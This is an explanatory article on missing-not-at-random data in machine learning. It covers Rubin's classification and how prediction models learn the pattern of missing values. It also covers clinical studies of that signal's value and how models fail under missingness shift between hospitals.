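# Missing-not-at-random data in machine learning: how models learn the pattern of missing values and fail when it changes

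## Missing data and what "missing not at random" means

Missing data are values that a data set has a place for but does not contain. They are common in medical records. A general practitioner who thinks a patient's heart is healthy will often not test the patient's cholesterol, so that field stays empty. Across thousands of patients, an empty field therefore becomes evidence that a doctor judged the patient to be at low risk. *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* (Groenwold, 2020) describes this case and adds that a patient without a cholesterol value probably has a better outlook than one with a value, whatever that value is.

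A machine-learning model trained on these records to predict heart disease can use the empty field as a clue. It will do well on new records from the same practice, where doctors leave the field empty for the same reasons. But in a clinic that tests everybody except when the laboratory is closed, an empty field is unrelated to risk, and a model that relies on it will make mistakes.

Gaps of this kind also occur outside medicine. *Learning from data with structured missingness* (Mitra, McGough and colleagues, 2023) lists surveys in which a "no" lets the respondent skip a block of questions, satellites that fail for a while or never pass over some regions, and data sets combined from studies with different measurements. Even so, most of the worked-out examples are medical, probably because almost every value in a patient's record depends on a human decision.

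### Notation

X = (X_1, ..., X_d) denotes the complete inputs for one example, including values that nobody measured, since a patient has a cholesterol level whether or not a doctor tests it. Y is the label to predict. The mask M has the same length as X, with M_j = 1 if X_j is missing and 0 if it is present (some authors use the opposite coding). The mask splits X into an observed part, X_obs, and a missing part, X_mis. If the inputs are age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and only cholesterol is missing, then M = (0, 0, 1), X_obs contains age and blood pressure, and X_mis contains cholesterol.

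The mask is different from the missingness mechanism, which is the process that determines which values go missing. In the clinic, the mechanism includes the doctor's habits, the laboratory's errors and the price of the test. It is written as the probability P(M | X, Y). Anyone with the data can see the masks, but the mechanism must be inferred, and quite different mechanisms can leave similar gaps.

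### Rubin's three classes

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused values to be missing. The standard classification of missing data grew out of this paper.

- Missing completely at random (MCAR): P(M | X) = P(M). The gaps have nothing to do with the data. Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data*, give the example of a laboratory technician who forgets to record a result, for reasons that have no connection with the patient.
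- Missing at random (MAR): P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs). The gaps depend only on values that the record contains. In an example from Mitra and colleagues, a physician decides by age who gets a battery of tests, and everyone's age is on file.
- Missing not at random (MNAR): the gaps depend on unobserved values, even after one takes X_obs into account. A clinician does not measure a patient's lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood in severe illness, because the clinician expects it to be normal. This example too comes from Digitale and colleagues.

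The names are misleading, because data can be MAR even when a strict rule determines which values are missing. If every patient below a certain age gets a test and nobody above it does, the data are MAR because age completely explains the gaps. If a physician instead chooses whom to test by suspected disease and doesn't record the suspicion, the data are MNAR. The class therefore depends on what the record contains as much as on what the doctor does. *Developing Clinical Prediction Models Using Primary Care Electronic Health Record Data* argues that blood pressure readings would be MAR only if the record captured all of the clinician's motives for taking them, which is unlikely when those motives include psychological and social impressions. According to *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis*, general practices also record smoking more often for smokers and body mass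 index more often for overweight people, so the value itself affects whether it is recorded.

In general, no test on the incomplete data alone can determine whether they are MAR or MNAR. As Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Missing Indicator Method*, such a test would need the missing values. People who claim that their data are MAR are either relying on knowledge of how the data were produced or assuming it without evidence.

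The definitions are less settled than textbooks suggest. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, note that Rubin's original paper does not mention MCAR (it uses the term "observed at random") and defines MAR as a condition only on the pattern of missing values that occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could occur. This difference once led two statisticians, Heitjan and Diggle, to disagree about a data set with no missing values. Heitjan called the data MAR, but Diggle disagreed because the variable could have been missing, with a probability that depended on its value. The stricter definition is the relevant one for prediction, because a deployed model will encounter patterns of missing values that were absent from its training data.

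### Ignorable missingness

The point of the classification was a result about likelihood, the probability of the data under given parameters. Suppose that θ describes how the data are distributed and φ describes the mechanism. The likelihood of what the analyst actually sees, namely x_obs and the mask m, is a sum over everything the missing values could have been:

Σ f_θ(x_obs, x_mis) · g_φ(m | x_obs, x_mis), summed over x_mis.

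Under MAR the second factor does not vary with x_mis, so it comes out of the sum:

g_φ(m | x_obs) · Σ f_θ(x_obs, x_mis).

If θ and φ are also "distinct", meaning that the value of one puts no restriction on the other, the factor in front of the sum doesn't affect which θ fits best. The missingness is then called ignorable, because the analyst can drop the factor and estimate θ without modeling the mechanism. Under MNAR the factor generally stays inside the sum, and dropping it usually biases the estimate.

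Ignorable missingness can still cause harm, and it doesn't justify deleting incomplete rows. In the example of the physician who tests by age, Mitra and colleagues observe that deleting them would remove every patient above 85.

### Two senses of "missing not at random"

Rubin's classes concern the relation between the mask and the missing inputs, but many machine-learning papers use MNAR for a relation between the mask and the label. *MultiModN* (Swamy, Satayeva and colleagues, 2023), a paper on networks that combine images, text and other kinds of input, defines MNAR as the situation in which the absence of an input "is predictive of the label". This is a different property, better called informative missingness, which means that the mask helps to predict Y even when X_obs is known.

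Data can be MNAR even when the missingness does not help predict the label. If rich people refuse to state their income in a survey, the missing incomes are MNAR in Rubin's sense, but the gaps do not help a model predict hay fever if hay fever is unrelated to income in that population. Van Ness and colleagues, who also distinguish the two ideas, call missingness informative whenever M and Y are dependent, and state that MAR and MNAR data always have this property as long as X and Y are related. The survey shows that this claim is too strong, because the inputs can be related to the label through pollen exposure while income alone determines which values are missing. Their definition is also too broad. If a doctor orders tests based on age and the disease depends on age, then M and Y are dependent, but a model that already has the patient's age gains nothing from the mask, a case they acknowledge.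 This is why the definition of informative missingness needs the words "beyond what X_obs already tells".

Missingness that depends on the label itself is a harder case, which falls between the two senses. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) considers a model that predicts severe brain injury after an accident and uses the patient's use of blood-thinning drugs as an input. Patients with a brain injury may be unable to say which drugs they take. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 patients have the injury, and that the drug field is empty for 80% of them and for 10% of the rest. Then 160 injured and 80 uninjured patients have an empty field. The risk of injury is two in three when the field is empty and about 5% when it is filled in.

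Whether these data are MAR or MNAR depends on whether the diagnosis is known. A researcher with the finished data set has every patient's diagnosis, so the gaps depend on a recorded variable and the data are MAR. A doctor in the emergency room uses the model because the diagnosis is still unknown, so the gaps depend on an unobserved variable. Catoire and colleagues therefore split MAR for the inputs into two conditions. When Y is recorded, M must be independent of X_mis given X_obs and Y. When Y is unknown, M must be independent of both X_mis and Y given X_obs. Ordinary MAR guarantees only the first condition.

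Papers that do not make the split give incompatible definitions of MAR. Digitale and colleagues include the outcome among the observed values on which missingness may depend under MAR. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (Rezvan, Schütz and colleagues, 2026) lets the mask depend on X and Y in general, but only on the available inputs under MAR. The accident example is MAR under the first definition but neither MCAR nor MAR under the second. It also does not fit the second paper's description of MNAR, which refers only to missing inputs.

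For prediction, missingness is ignorable if, given the observed inputs, it does not depend on the unobserved inputs or the label Y: P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X_obs). Bayes' rule then gives P(Y | X_obs, M) = P(Y | X_obs), so the mask does not help predict Y. The table sorts the examples.

| Why the value is missing | Class when Y is on record | Class when Y is unknown | Informative about Y? |
|---|---|---|---|
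| A technician forgets to record a result | MCAR | MCAR | No |
| A doctor tests by age, which is on file | MAR | MAR | No, once the model has age |
| An injured patient cannot name any drugs | MAR | MNAR | Yes |
| Heavier patients avoid the scale, and weight raises the risk | MNAR | MNAR | Yes |
| Rich people hide an income that has no bearing on Y | MNAR | MNAR | No |

The term "missingness bias" can cause confusion because *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) uses it for a separate problem, the distortion that arises when researchers delete inputs to explain a model's predictions.

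### Why prediction differs from inference

Rubin's theory is about estimating parameters, which statisticians call inference. Someone who wants to know how strongly cholesterol affects heart disease needs an unbiased coefficient, and uneven testing makes that harder to get. But if the goal is only to predict heart disease, an empty field that goes with low risk is useful evidence. Catoire and colleagues express this as a choice between two targets, P(Y | X_obs) and P(Y | X_obs, M). The second also uses M, the pattern of missing values, so the best possible prediction from it (the Bayes predictor) is at least as accurate as the best from the first.

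Deleting incomplete rows is generally safe for estimating parameters only under MCAR. For prediction, however, a suitable model trained on enough complete rows learns the right probabilities for a new patient who also has no missing values. This holds under any missingness mechanism, provided the mechanism is the same for the new patient as for the training data.

A predictive model also has to handle missing values twice, in training and in use, whereas statistical inference involves only one data set. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (2019) gives this as the reason Rubin's framework does not suffice for supervised learning.

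Most models need a number in every field, so analysts have to fill in missing values, which is called imputation. They can use a constant such as zero or the average, an estimate from the other inputs, or a random draw from the plausible values. Multiple imputation makes several random fills, analyses each completed data set and pools the results, so that the final result reflects the uncertainty about the missing values. An analyst can also add a missing indicator, M_j, as an extra input, which lets the model treat a filled-in average differently from a measured value that happens to equal the average.

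Two common measures of performance in this field are AUROC and calibration. The AUROC, which medical statisticians call the c-statistic, is the chance that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match actual rates. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it assigns a 20% risk will fall ill. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, for example if it predicts twice the true risk for everyone.

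Groenwold used both measures in a simulation with 20,000 artificial patients for training and 20,000 for testing. About 34% of them had the outcome, which depended on one predictor that doctors could measure and one that nobody recorded. The measurable predictor was missing for about half the patients, mostly those with low values of both predictors and hence low risk. A model trained and tested on complete measurements reached a c-statistic of 0.663. With about half the measurements missing, a model with imputed averages and a missing indicator reached 0.699. The ranking improved because the pattern of missing values carried information about the unrecorded predictor. Multiple imputation, which is meant to keep such information out of the estimates, reached 0.622. For patients without a measurement, the indicator model predicted a risk of about 20%, which was the actual rate in that group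 of the training data.

In these results, the missingness mechanism was the same in training and testing. *Comparison of missing data handling methods for variant pathogenicity predictors* quotes Sarle's remark that the MAR and MCAR categories are "important for estimation but not prediction". That view is defensible as long as the mechanism stays the same, but the mechanism can change when doctors change their habits.

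Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A spurious feature is an input that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a hospital's logo on the X-rays of its sickest patients. The mask can also be a spurious feature. Swamy and colleagues describe a model that has learned to associate the absence of an advanced scan with mild disease, because doctors at the training hospital did not order scans for mild cases. At a hospital that cannot afford the scanner, the same model will rate severely ill patients as mild. The disease is the same at both hospitals, but the reason the scan is missing has changed. Researchers call this missingness shift.

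## How a model learns the missingness pattern

A model can learn the mask most obviously from missing indicators, but also from the filled-in values, the way the algorithm handles gaps, and the number and timing of measurements. An analyst worried about missingness shift therefore can't hide the mask from the model just by deleting the indicator columns.

### Routes from the mask to the model

An indicator column is the most direct route. For one incomplete input X, one complete input Z and a yes/no label, a logistic regression with an indicator has the form

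logit P(Y = 1) = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γM,

where X holds a filled-in value whenever M = 1. The coefficient γ is the amount by which a gap raises or lowers the log-odds of the outcome. If the input is a category, the analyst can add "missing" as one more category, which does the same work without an extra column.

A model can learn which values were missing even when the gaps are filled with a constant. If an analyst replaces every missing cholesterol value with the average, 5.2137, hardly any real measurement will equal that number exactly, so a decision tree can isolate the untested patients with two splits, one just below the average and one just above. With an extreme fill such as −999, it needs only one split. Fills that look clinically sensible can be just as easy to spot. Sun, Engelhard and colleagues (2024), in *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical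 prediction models*, tested a method that fills each gap with the midpoint of the test's normal range. For potassium, with a normal range of 3.5 to 5.0, the midpoint is 4.25. Laboratories usually report potassium to one decimal place, so a value of 4.25 is almost certainly a fill. For sodium, the midpoint is 140, which is also a common result, so the fill is hard to distinguish from real measurements.

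Estimating missing values from the other inputs leaves a different pattern in the data. If the estimates come from a fixed formula, such as a + b × age, every untested patient lies exactly on a line, while tested patients scatter around it.

Decision trees often don't need missing values to be filled in. *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues, 2021) describes the rule used by a common implementation of gradient-boosted trees. At each split, the algorithm tries sending all the rows with a missing value to the left branch and then to the right, and keeps whichever choice reduces the error more. If untested patients have a low risk, they will tend to end up in the branch with the low-risk patients. The missingness mask is then part of the tree's structure rather than a separate column that could be deleted.

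Neural networks that combine several modalities often put a placeholder (padding) in place of a missing image or text, and they can learn to recognise it just as a tree can isolate a constant. Sun and colleagues also tested trainable placeholders. In this version, each laboratory test has one short vector that stands for "missing" and another that the network multiplies by the measured value, and training adjusts both.

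A model can also learn the missingness pattern from records that extend over time, since its inputs may include the number of measurements or the hours since the last one. A count of zero is equivalent to a missing indicator. Many systems also carry the last measured value forward until a new one arrives. If a patient's lactate then stays identical for ten hours, probably nobody repeated the test.

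### The best possible prediction

If the aim is to minimise the average squared error, the best prediction from an incomplete record is the Bayes predictor:

f̃(X_obs, M) = E[Y | X_obs, M].

For a yes/no label, the Bayes predictor is the probability of a "yes". With d inputs there are 2^d possible masks, so Le Morvan and colleagues treat the Bayes predictor as up to 2^d separate functions. For age, blood pressure and cholesterol there are eight: one function of all three inputs, three of two inputs, three of one input, and a constant for patients with all three values missing. For 50 inputs there are more than 10^15 functions.

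These functions differ by more than the absence of a term, because the remaining inputs have to stand in for the missing one. Older people tend to have higher cholesterol, so a model without the cholesterol value should give more weight to age than a model that has it. If Y = f*(X) + noise, and the noise averages zero given X_obs and M, then the function for a particular mask m is

f̃_m(x_obs) = E[f*(x_obs, X_mis) | X_obs = x_obs, M = m].

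In words, we average f* over the plausible values of the missing inputs. The mask always determines which inputs to average over. If missingness is not ignorable, the mask also changes how plausible each value is. For example, if a doctor chose not to test someone's cholesterol, low values are more likely than for a random person of the same age.

Training pushes a model towards this predictor. The mask lowers the smallest achievable squared error by

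E[(E[Y | X_obs, M] − E[Y | X_obs])²],

which is zero when missingness is ignorable and positive whenever the mask changes the expected label. The accident patients who cannot name their drugs show how large this can be. With the same invented numbers as before, a model that ignores the drug field entirely can do no better than predict the overall injury rate, 20%, for everyone, with an average squared error of 0.16. A model that knows only whether the field is empty gets this down to 0.091. The training procedure has no reason to treat this improvement differently from one that comes from a blood test, and neither does an evaluation on held-out patients from the same hospital.

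### Why filling in values does not hide the mask

Le Morvan and colleagues study smooth functions that fill in missing values from the observed ones, which include constants and most of the deterministic fills above. They prove that for almost all such functions, the fill and a universally consistent learner trained on the completed data together approach the Bayes predictor E[Y | X_obs, M], even though the learner never receives M. A learner is universally consistent if its error approaches the best achievable as the data grow, whatever their distribution. The result holds under every missingness mechanism, including MNAR, and for any number of incomplete inputs, and it extends from numerical labels to yes/no labels.

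If patients are plotted with age on the horizontal axis and cholesterol on the vertical axis, complete records are spread over the plot. If the analyst fills in missing cholesterol values with 5.2, every patient without a cholesterol value lies on the horizontal line at 5.2. If missing ages are filled in with 50, those patients lie on the vertical line at 50, and patients missing both values lie where the lines cross. When the measurements are continuous, the chance that a complete record falls exactly on either line is zero. A point's position therefore shows which of its values were missing, and a sufficiently flexible model can make separate predictions for the points on each line.

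The same holds in higher dimensions. Records with k observed inputs out of d lie on a k-dimensional surface, and the learner can use the right function on each surface. This fails only if two surfaces of the same dimension overlap in more than a negligible set of points. Suppose a record has a blood pressure reading for each arm, and the analyst replaces a missing reading with the one from the other arm. Patients who lack the left reading and patients who lack the right one lie on the same diagonal line, so a record of (130, 130) could have come from either group. Le Morvan and colleagues use a theorem from topology to show that almost all smooth fills avoid such overlaps.

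The theorem has practical limits. Real measurements are rounded, as with sodium, so a filled-in value can equal a measured one. The theorem also does not cover random draws, because they are not a fixed function of the observed values. If the analyst draws each fill from the measured values of otherwise similar patients, completed records look like records that were complete from the start, and the model can learn no more about the mask than X_obs reveals. This probably explains much of why multiple imputation scored low in Groenwold's simulation, where the mask contained information found nowhere else in the record.

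The theorem's most important limit is that it applies to unlimited data. The function to be learned may jump abruptly, and such functions are hard to learn from a finite sample. Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025) give a simple example in *Deep learning with missing data*. An input X is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is 3X² plus a little noise, and 30% of the values of X are missing completely at random and filled with zero. When a measured X is close to zero, so is the label. When X is missing, the best guess is the average label, 1. The correct prediction is therefore close to 0 on either side of zero but jumps to 1 at exactly zero. Their neural network trained on 1,000 filled-in examples got the predictions around zero wrong, and a network that also received the indicator got them right.

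In this example, values are missing purely by chance, so the mask adds no information about the label beyond what X_obs provides. The network still needs the mask to distinguish filled-in zeros from measurements. An indicator therefore has two functions that are easy to confuse. It marks which numbers are real, which is useful under any missingness mechanism. It may also carry evidence about the label, and this evidence can mislead the model when the mechanism changes. Deleting the column partly removes both functions.

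Leaving out missingness indicators weakens the signal about which values were missing. Le Morvan and colleagues simulated data with 50 inputs, deleted half of all values and trained networks on 100,000 examples. When the chance that a value was missing depended on the value itself, adding the mask, which marks the missing values, to the filled-in data markedly improved the predictions, whether the gaps were filled with averages or with estimates from the other inputs. Even with that much data, the networks had not recovered everything from the fills alone. How much of the mask a model recovers without indicators depends on the fill, the learner and the amount of data, so an analyst can't determine it from the list of input columns.

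### Methods that use missingness on purpose

Many researchers deliberately help the model use the mask. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 36 papers on methods for doing this in clinical prediction. Twenty-four of them add indicators or summaries of the measuring process, such as counts, rates and intervals, to the inputs. This takes little work and is easy to explain. But indicators can double the number of inputs, and in a plain regression each one shifts the prediction by the same amount whatever the rest of the record contains.

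Pattern submodels avoid that restriction by fitting a separate model for each mask. In an example from Sisk and colleagues, a model predicts death in intensive care from blood pressure, which is always recorded, and bilirubin, a substance the liver clears from the blood, which is sometimes missing. The analyst fits one regression for patients with both values and another for patients with blood pressure only. This estimates the functions f̃_m directly and needs no assumption about why values are missing. However, there can be too many masks to fit a model for each. The twelve laboratory tests that Sun and colleagues studied allow 4,096 masks, most of which would have few patients or none. An analyst can fit submodels for only the common masks, but then needs another method for the rest.

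For hourly data, researchers turned to recurrent neural networks, which read a series step by step and carry a summary forward. Singh, Sato and Ohkuma report in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care* that Lipton and colleagues greatly improved on the baseline network in 2016 with a very simple method, filling the gaps with zeros and adding a missingness indicator for every variable. A later network by Che and colleagues, GRU-D, also used the time since the last measurement. According to Sisk and colleagues, it moves the last value towards the average as the value ages, so an old measurement influences the prediction less than a recent one.

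More recent methods are designed to share information between masks. NeuMiss, the network that Le Morvan and colleagues adapted, multiplies its internal values by the mask at each of a series of layers, so it uses the same weights for every pattern. In their simulations, it outperformed every method that filled in the data before fitting a predictor, except reference methods that had access to the true distribution.

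Ma and colleagues developed Pattern Embedded Neural Networks because networks can overfit to plain missingness indicators. In an extension of their example to 50 inputs, only the first input affects the label. Two masks that agree on that input should lead to the same prediction, even if their zeros and ones differ for the other 49. With 1,000 training examples, almost every example may have a unique mask. A network that receives the raw indicators then overfits, and Ma and colleagues found that it can do worse than a network without indicators.

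Their remedy uses three networks, which they train together:

prediction = f₃(f₁(z), f₂(m)).

The network f₁ processes the filled-in inputs z, f₂ compresses the mask into a few numbers (three in this example), and f₃ combines their outputs. Because the networks are trained only to predict well, f₂ tends to assign similar numbers to masks that require similar predictions. When Ma and colleagues plotted the compressed masks, those with the first input present and those with it missing formed separate clusters, although the clusters overlapped more as the number of inputs grew.

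The method also has a proven guarantee when the masks fall into groups within which the best prediction is the same function of the filled-in inputs. In typical cases, the error then shrinks with more data about as fast as it would if the groups were known in advance. The guarantee requires no assumption about the missingness mechanism, but new examples must come from the same distribution as the training data, including their masks. The method consistently outperformed ordinary networks in experiments on simulated data, on handwritten digits and medical scans with artificial gaps, and on credit records with real gaps.

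The assumption that masks form groups seems reasonable for hospital data. Sharafoddini, Dubin and colleagues (2019), in *A New Insight Into Missing Data in Intensive Care Unit Patient Profiles*, looked at 36 laboratory tests and found seven sets that doctors almost always order together, such as the liver tests and the blood gases. As a result, far fewer than the 2^36 possible masks occur.

### How much the mask predicts in hospital data

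Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, compared how well test results and the timing of test orders predicted whether patients would be alive three years later. They used the records of 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year. For each of 272 types of test, they picked one result per patient at random. All their models adjusted for age, sex and race.

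For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a patient had the test at all was associated with survival. Tested patients were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and more likely to live for the other 22, which included cholesterol and prostate tests that the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. A missing cholesterol result therefore went with worse survival in Boston, whereas it goes with a better outlook in Groenwold's example from general practice. The outcomes are not identical, but the contrast suggests how much the meaning of a missing result depends on local testing habits.

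The timing of a test, meaning the hour, the weekday and the interval since the previous test, often predicted survival better than the result did. Agniel and colleagues had pairs of consecutive measurements for 210 tests. The result or the timing improved the prediction for 174 of these, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of the 174. In their main example, the white blood cell count, 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, compared with 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm. A blood test at 4 am usually means that someone was worried about the patient, or at least that the patient was already in hospital.

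This comparison concerns the timing of tests that doctors ordered, so it is only indirect evidence about missing values. Agniel and colleagues also deliberately kept their models simple, using one type of test at a time. A model with a patient's full history might gain much less from the timing of tests.

Sharafoddini and colleagues tested whether the mask itself could predict death in the hospital or within 30 days after discharge from intensive care, using the records of up to 32,618 adults in intensive care at another Boston hospital. A logistic regression given only the 36 missingness indicators reached an AUROC of 0.684 for 30-day mortality. Averaged across their models, the AUROC was 0.602 with the indicators alone, 0.639 with an established severity score, and 0.726 with both. The mask therefore contained information missing from the score, even though the score already includes vital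 signs, several laboratory values and chronic diseases.

It is less clear how much the indicators add to the actual laboratory values, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The abstract gives a maximum gain of 0.043 in AUROC, but the main text gives an average of 0.051 and a maximum of 0.121. The imputation methods also affect the gain. Both fill missing entries with measured values from other patients, which hides the mask well, so the models without indicators had little chance of recovering it.

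Indicators also made up more than 40% of the inputs that an automatic selection method kept, and about 60% or more on the third day. Sharafoddini and colleagues suggest that almost all patients get the same tests on their first day in intensive care, and that doctors become more selective later. If so, the mask is most informative when doctors have the most discretion over which tests to order.

Sun and colleagues' data from 105,198 patients on the general wards of Duke University Hospital show the same contrast between routine and discretionary tests. Patients who later died on the ward or went to intensive care had about 1.25 times as many routine measurements, such as sodium, as other patients. But they were five times as likely to have had an arterial blood gas test and three times as likely to have had a lactate test. These figures cover the whole stay, so they may include tests that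 doctors ordered when the patient was already visibly getting worse. Imputation by random draws from similar patients did worst in all three types of prediction model. A separate "unknown" category and the trainable placeholders did best in the recurrent network.

Singh and colleagues found that the benefit depends on the task. They trained recurrent networks on 48,336 intensive-care records, replacing missing values with zeros, both with and without indicators. The indicators helped when the network saw a patient's whole record before making one prediction, most of all when it predicted length of stay. In this setting, they also helped predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, even though the test patients came from a different hospital system than the training patients. However, when the network had to predict sepsis every hour, as a bedside alarm would, the indicators led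 to earlier detection but more false alarms, and the AUROC fell slightly. The confidence intervals overlap, so the safest reading is that the indicators didn't help on this task.

The contrast may arise partly because a complete record includes the tests and treatments that followed doctors' suspicion of sepsis, most of which are unavailable for an hourly prediction. The gains from indicators may also understate what the mask contributes, because the networks without indicators could still partly detect missing values from the zeros.

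*Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) has the most striking figures of these studies but is the hardest to interpret. It examined VC-MAES, a commercial early-warning score that predicts death, cardiac arrest or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within six hours, using 6,039 admissions at a South Korean hospital. Of these admissions, 217 ended in such an event. Lactate was missing for 83% of the patients without an event and 7% of those with one.

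VC-MAES reached an AUROC of 0.918 with the actual clinical values and normal values in place of tests that nobody had ordered. Its AUROC was 0.885 (0.883 in the main text) when the gaps were filled with random values near the average, and 0.827 with chained-equation imputation, which repeatedly estimates each incomplete input from the others. Both results were worse than the 0.896 it reached with only vital signs and age, and normal values for everything else, including laboratory results. The random values raised the average score of patients without an event from 7.7 to 10.6 but hardly changed the score of patients with an event, so the harm came mainly from false alarms.

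Sim and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss of the information in the gaps, which is plausible, but some of it may simply reflect unfamiliar inputs. VC-MAES fills in normal values for tests without a result, and the researchers seem to have changed these values only when they tested the model, without retraining it. They also drew the random values separately for patients with and without an event. This is odd because it puts information about the outcome into the inputs, which should have improved performance if anything.

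A smaller experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Sim and colleagues trained two new models with the same architecture. The first used vital signs and age. The second also used an indicator of whether doctors had ordered laboratory tests, but not the test results. Adding the indicator raised the AUROC from 0.831 to 0.849. The table shows this result alongside those of Singh and colleagues.

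| Study | Prediction | AUROC without indicators | AUROC with indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Death in hospital | 0.830 | 0.842 |
| Singh and colleagues | Length of stay, above or below three days | 0.737 | 0.814 |
| Singh and colleagues | Sepsis, from the whole record | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Singh and colleagues | Sepsis, hour by hour | 0.766 | 0.757 |
| Sim and colleagues | Deterioration within six hours | 0.831 | 0.849 |

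Apart from length of stay, the gains are modest, between 0.01 and 0.02, though Sharafoddini and colleagues cite literature that treats a gain of 0.01 as clinically meaningful.

### The case for using the signal

Some of what a model learns from missingness is useful clinical information. A doctor who orders a blood test at 4 am has seen the patient, and the record captures much of what the doctor noticed only through that order. Agniel and colleagues argue that the order reflects the doctor's experience and intuition, and object to treating such effects as noise. A model that ignores the mask discards this information, so it will rank patients less accurately, which in an early-warning system can mean missed emergencies. Sisk and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who build clinical prediction models consider methods that use the missingness pattern.

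How useful an accurate risk score is depends on who reads it. If the score rises because a doctor has ordered a lactate test, that doctor learns little from it, but it may still help a night team covering several wards or a manager planning beds. Singh and colleagues likewise see the most promise in administrative tasks such as predicting length of stay, where the gain was largest.

The case also depends on measuring practice staying the same. Sisk and colleagues see no problem as long as a model is used where it was developed, but warn that it may not transfer to places with different measurement protocols. Agniel and colleagues caution that their own survival model, based on test timing, might be useful only at the two hospitals that supplied the data, and would need updating even there as practice changed.

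## Why a change in missingness breaks the model

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 patients are ill, and that a model has to identify them from a single test. The test is right 80% of the time in both groups: 80% of ill patients who take it test positive (its sensitivity), and 80% of healthy patients who take it test negative (its specificity). At the hospital that supplies the training data, doctors test every ill patient but only 20% of the healthy ones, because they can often see that somebody is well. The records then look like this:

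| | Positive | Negative | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| Healthy patients | 20 | 80 | 400 |
| Share who are ill | 95% | 56% | 0% |

The bottom row is the Bayes predictor for these data. The risk of illness is 95% after a positive result and 56% after a negative one. Both are above the threshold of 0.5, so the best rule predicts "ill" for everyone who had the test. This rule is right about all 500 ill patients and the 400 untested healthy ones, an accuracy of 90%. The AUROC is about 0.96, because the ill patient scores higher in 92.8% of pairs of one ill and one healthy patient and ties in another 6.4%, and ties count half.

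Now suppose other hospitals use the model. Their patients and their test are the same, but their doctors choose different patients to test. The table compares the model's performance with the best possible performance on the same records.

| Who has no test result | Model's accuracy | Model's AUROC | Best possible accuracy | Best possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the healthy, none of the ill (as in training) | 90% | 0.96 | 90% | 0.96 |
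| Nobody | 50% | 0.80 | 80% | 0.80 |
| A random 40% of all patients | 50% | 0.61 | 68% | 0.75 |
| 80% of the ill, none of the healthy | 10% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.96 |

If everyone gets the test, the model classifies everyone as ill. It still ranks patients as well as the test allows, since positive results score higher than negative ones, but it is poorly calibrated and its predicted risks are too high. It predicts a risk of 95% after a positive result, when the true figure is now 80%, and 56% after a negative one, when the true figure is 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.7, for example, would bring the accuracy back to 80%.

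When tests are missing at random, a threshold of 0.7 would also raise the accuracy to the best possible 68%, but changing the threshold cannot correct the ranking. The model gives the 400 untested patients a risk of zero, although half of them are ill. It ranks them below patients with a negative result, but they belong between the negatives and the positives. Random missingness therefore harms both the ranking and the calibration. The problem is easy to overlook because the average predicted risk is 45%, close to the true 50%, and the share of missing results is 40%, the same as in training.

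The last row could describe a hospital where most ill patients are too unwell to take the test. Here the model tends to rank ill patients as lower risk than healthy ones, and reversing its predictions would make them much better.

Groenwold's simulation shows a milder version of the same sequence. The model with imputed averages and a missing indicator had a c-statistic of 0.699 when the missingness mechanism stayed the same. When every test patient had a measurement, its c-statistic was 0.663, as good as that of a model trained on complete data, but it overestimated risk by about 10 percentage points on average. When a random half of the measurements were missing, its c-statistic fell to 0.541. When all measurements were missing, only a variant that filled the gaps with zeros could run, and its c-statistic was 0.500 because it predicted the same risk for everyone.

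No method was best in every setting. Multiple imputation did worse than the indicator while the missingness mechanism stayed the same, but scored 0.663 when a random half of the values was missing. That score looks too good, because it equals the score with complete data. The imputation used the outcome, apparently in the test data as well, and a doctor would not know the outcome when making a prediction.

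### A definition of missingness shift

Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, gave the problem its formal definition. Let p stand for probabilities in the source, where the model is trained, and q for probabilities in the target, where it is used. A missingness shift occurs when

p(X, Y) = q(X, Y), but p(M | X, Y) ≠ q(M | X, Y).

The complete inputs and labels have the same distribution in both settings, and only the mechanism that hides some inputs differs. In the example above, p(M = 1 | healthy) is 0.8, and q(M = 1 | healthy) is 0 at the hospital that tests everyone.

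Researchers usually sort distribution shifts into three other types. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, but P(Y | X) stays the same. In a label shift, the label becomes more or less common, but P(X | Y) stays the same. In a concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. A pure missingness shift involves none of these in the complete data, but it can produce any of them in the data a model receives. In the example, the share of patients with a positive result who are ill falls from 95% to 80% when everyone gets the test. In the records, this looks like a concept shift, as if the test had become worse, although neither the disease nor the test has changed.

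Two real hospitals seldom differ only in their missing values, so the definition is an idealisation. Stokes, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Adaptation under MNAR Missingness*, compared 57 inputs in intensive-care records from two regions of the United States. On average, about 18% of the values were missing in the South and 13% in the Northeast. More than 30 of the inputs had no missing values in the Northeast, compared with fewer than five in the South. Stokes and colleagues think that policies and procedures explain at least part of this difference, but they expect the patients to differ too. If a model does badly when it is moved from one region to the other, it may be because of several shifts at once.

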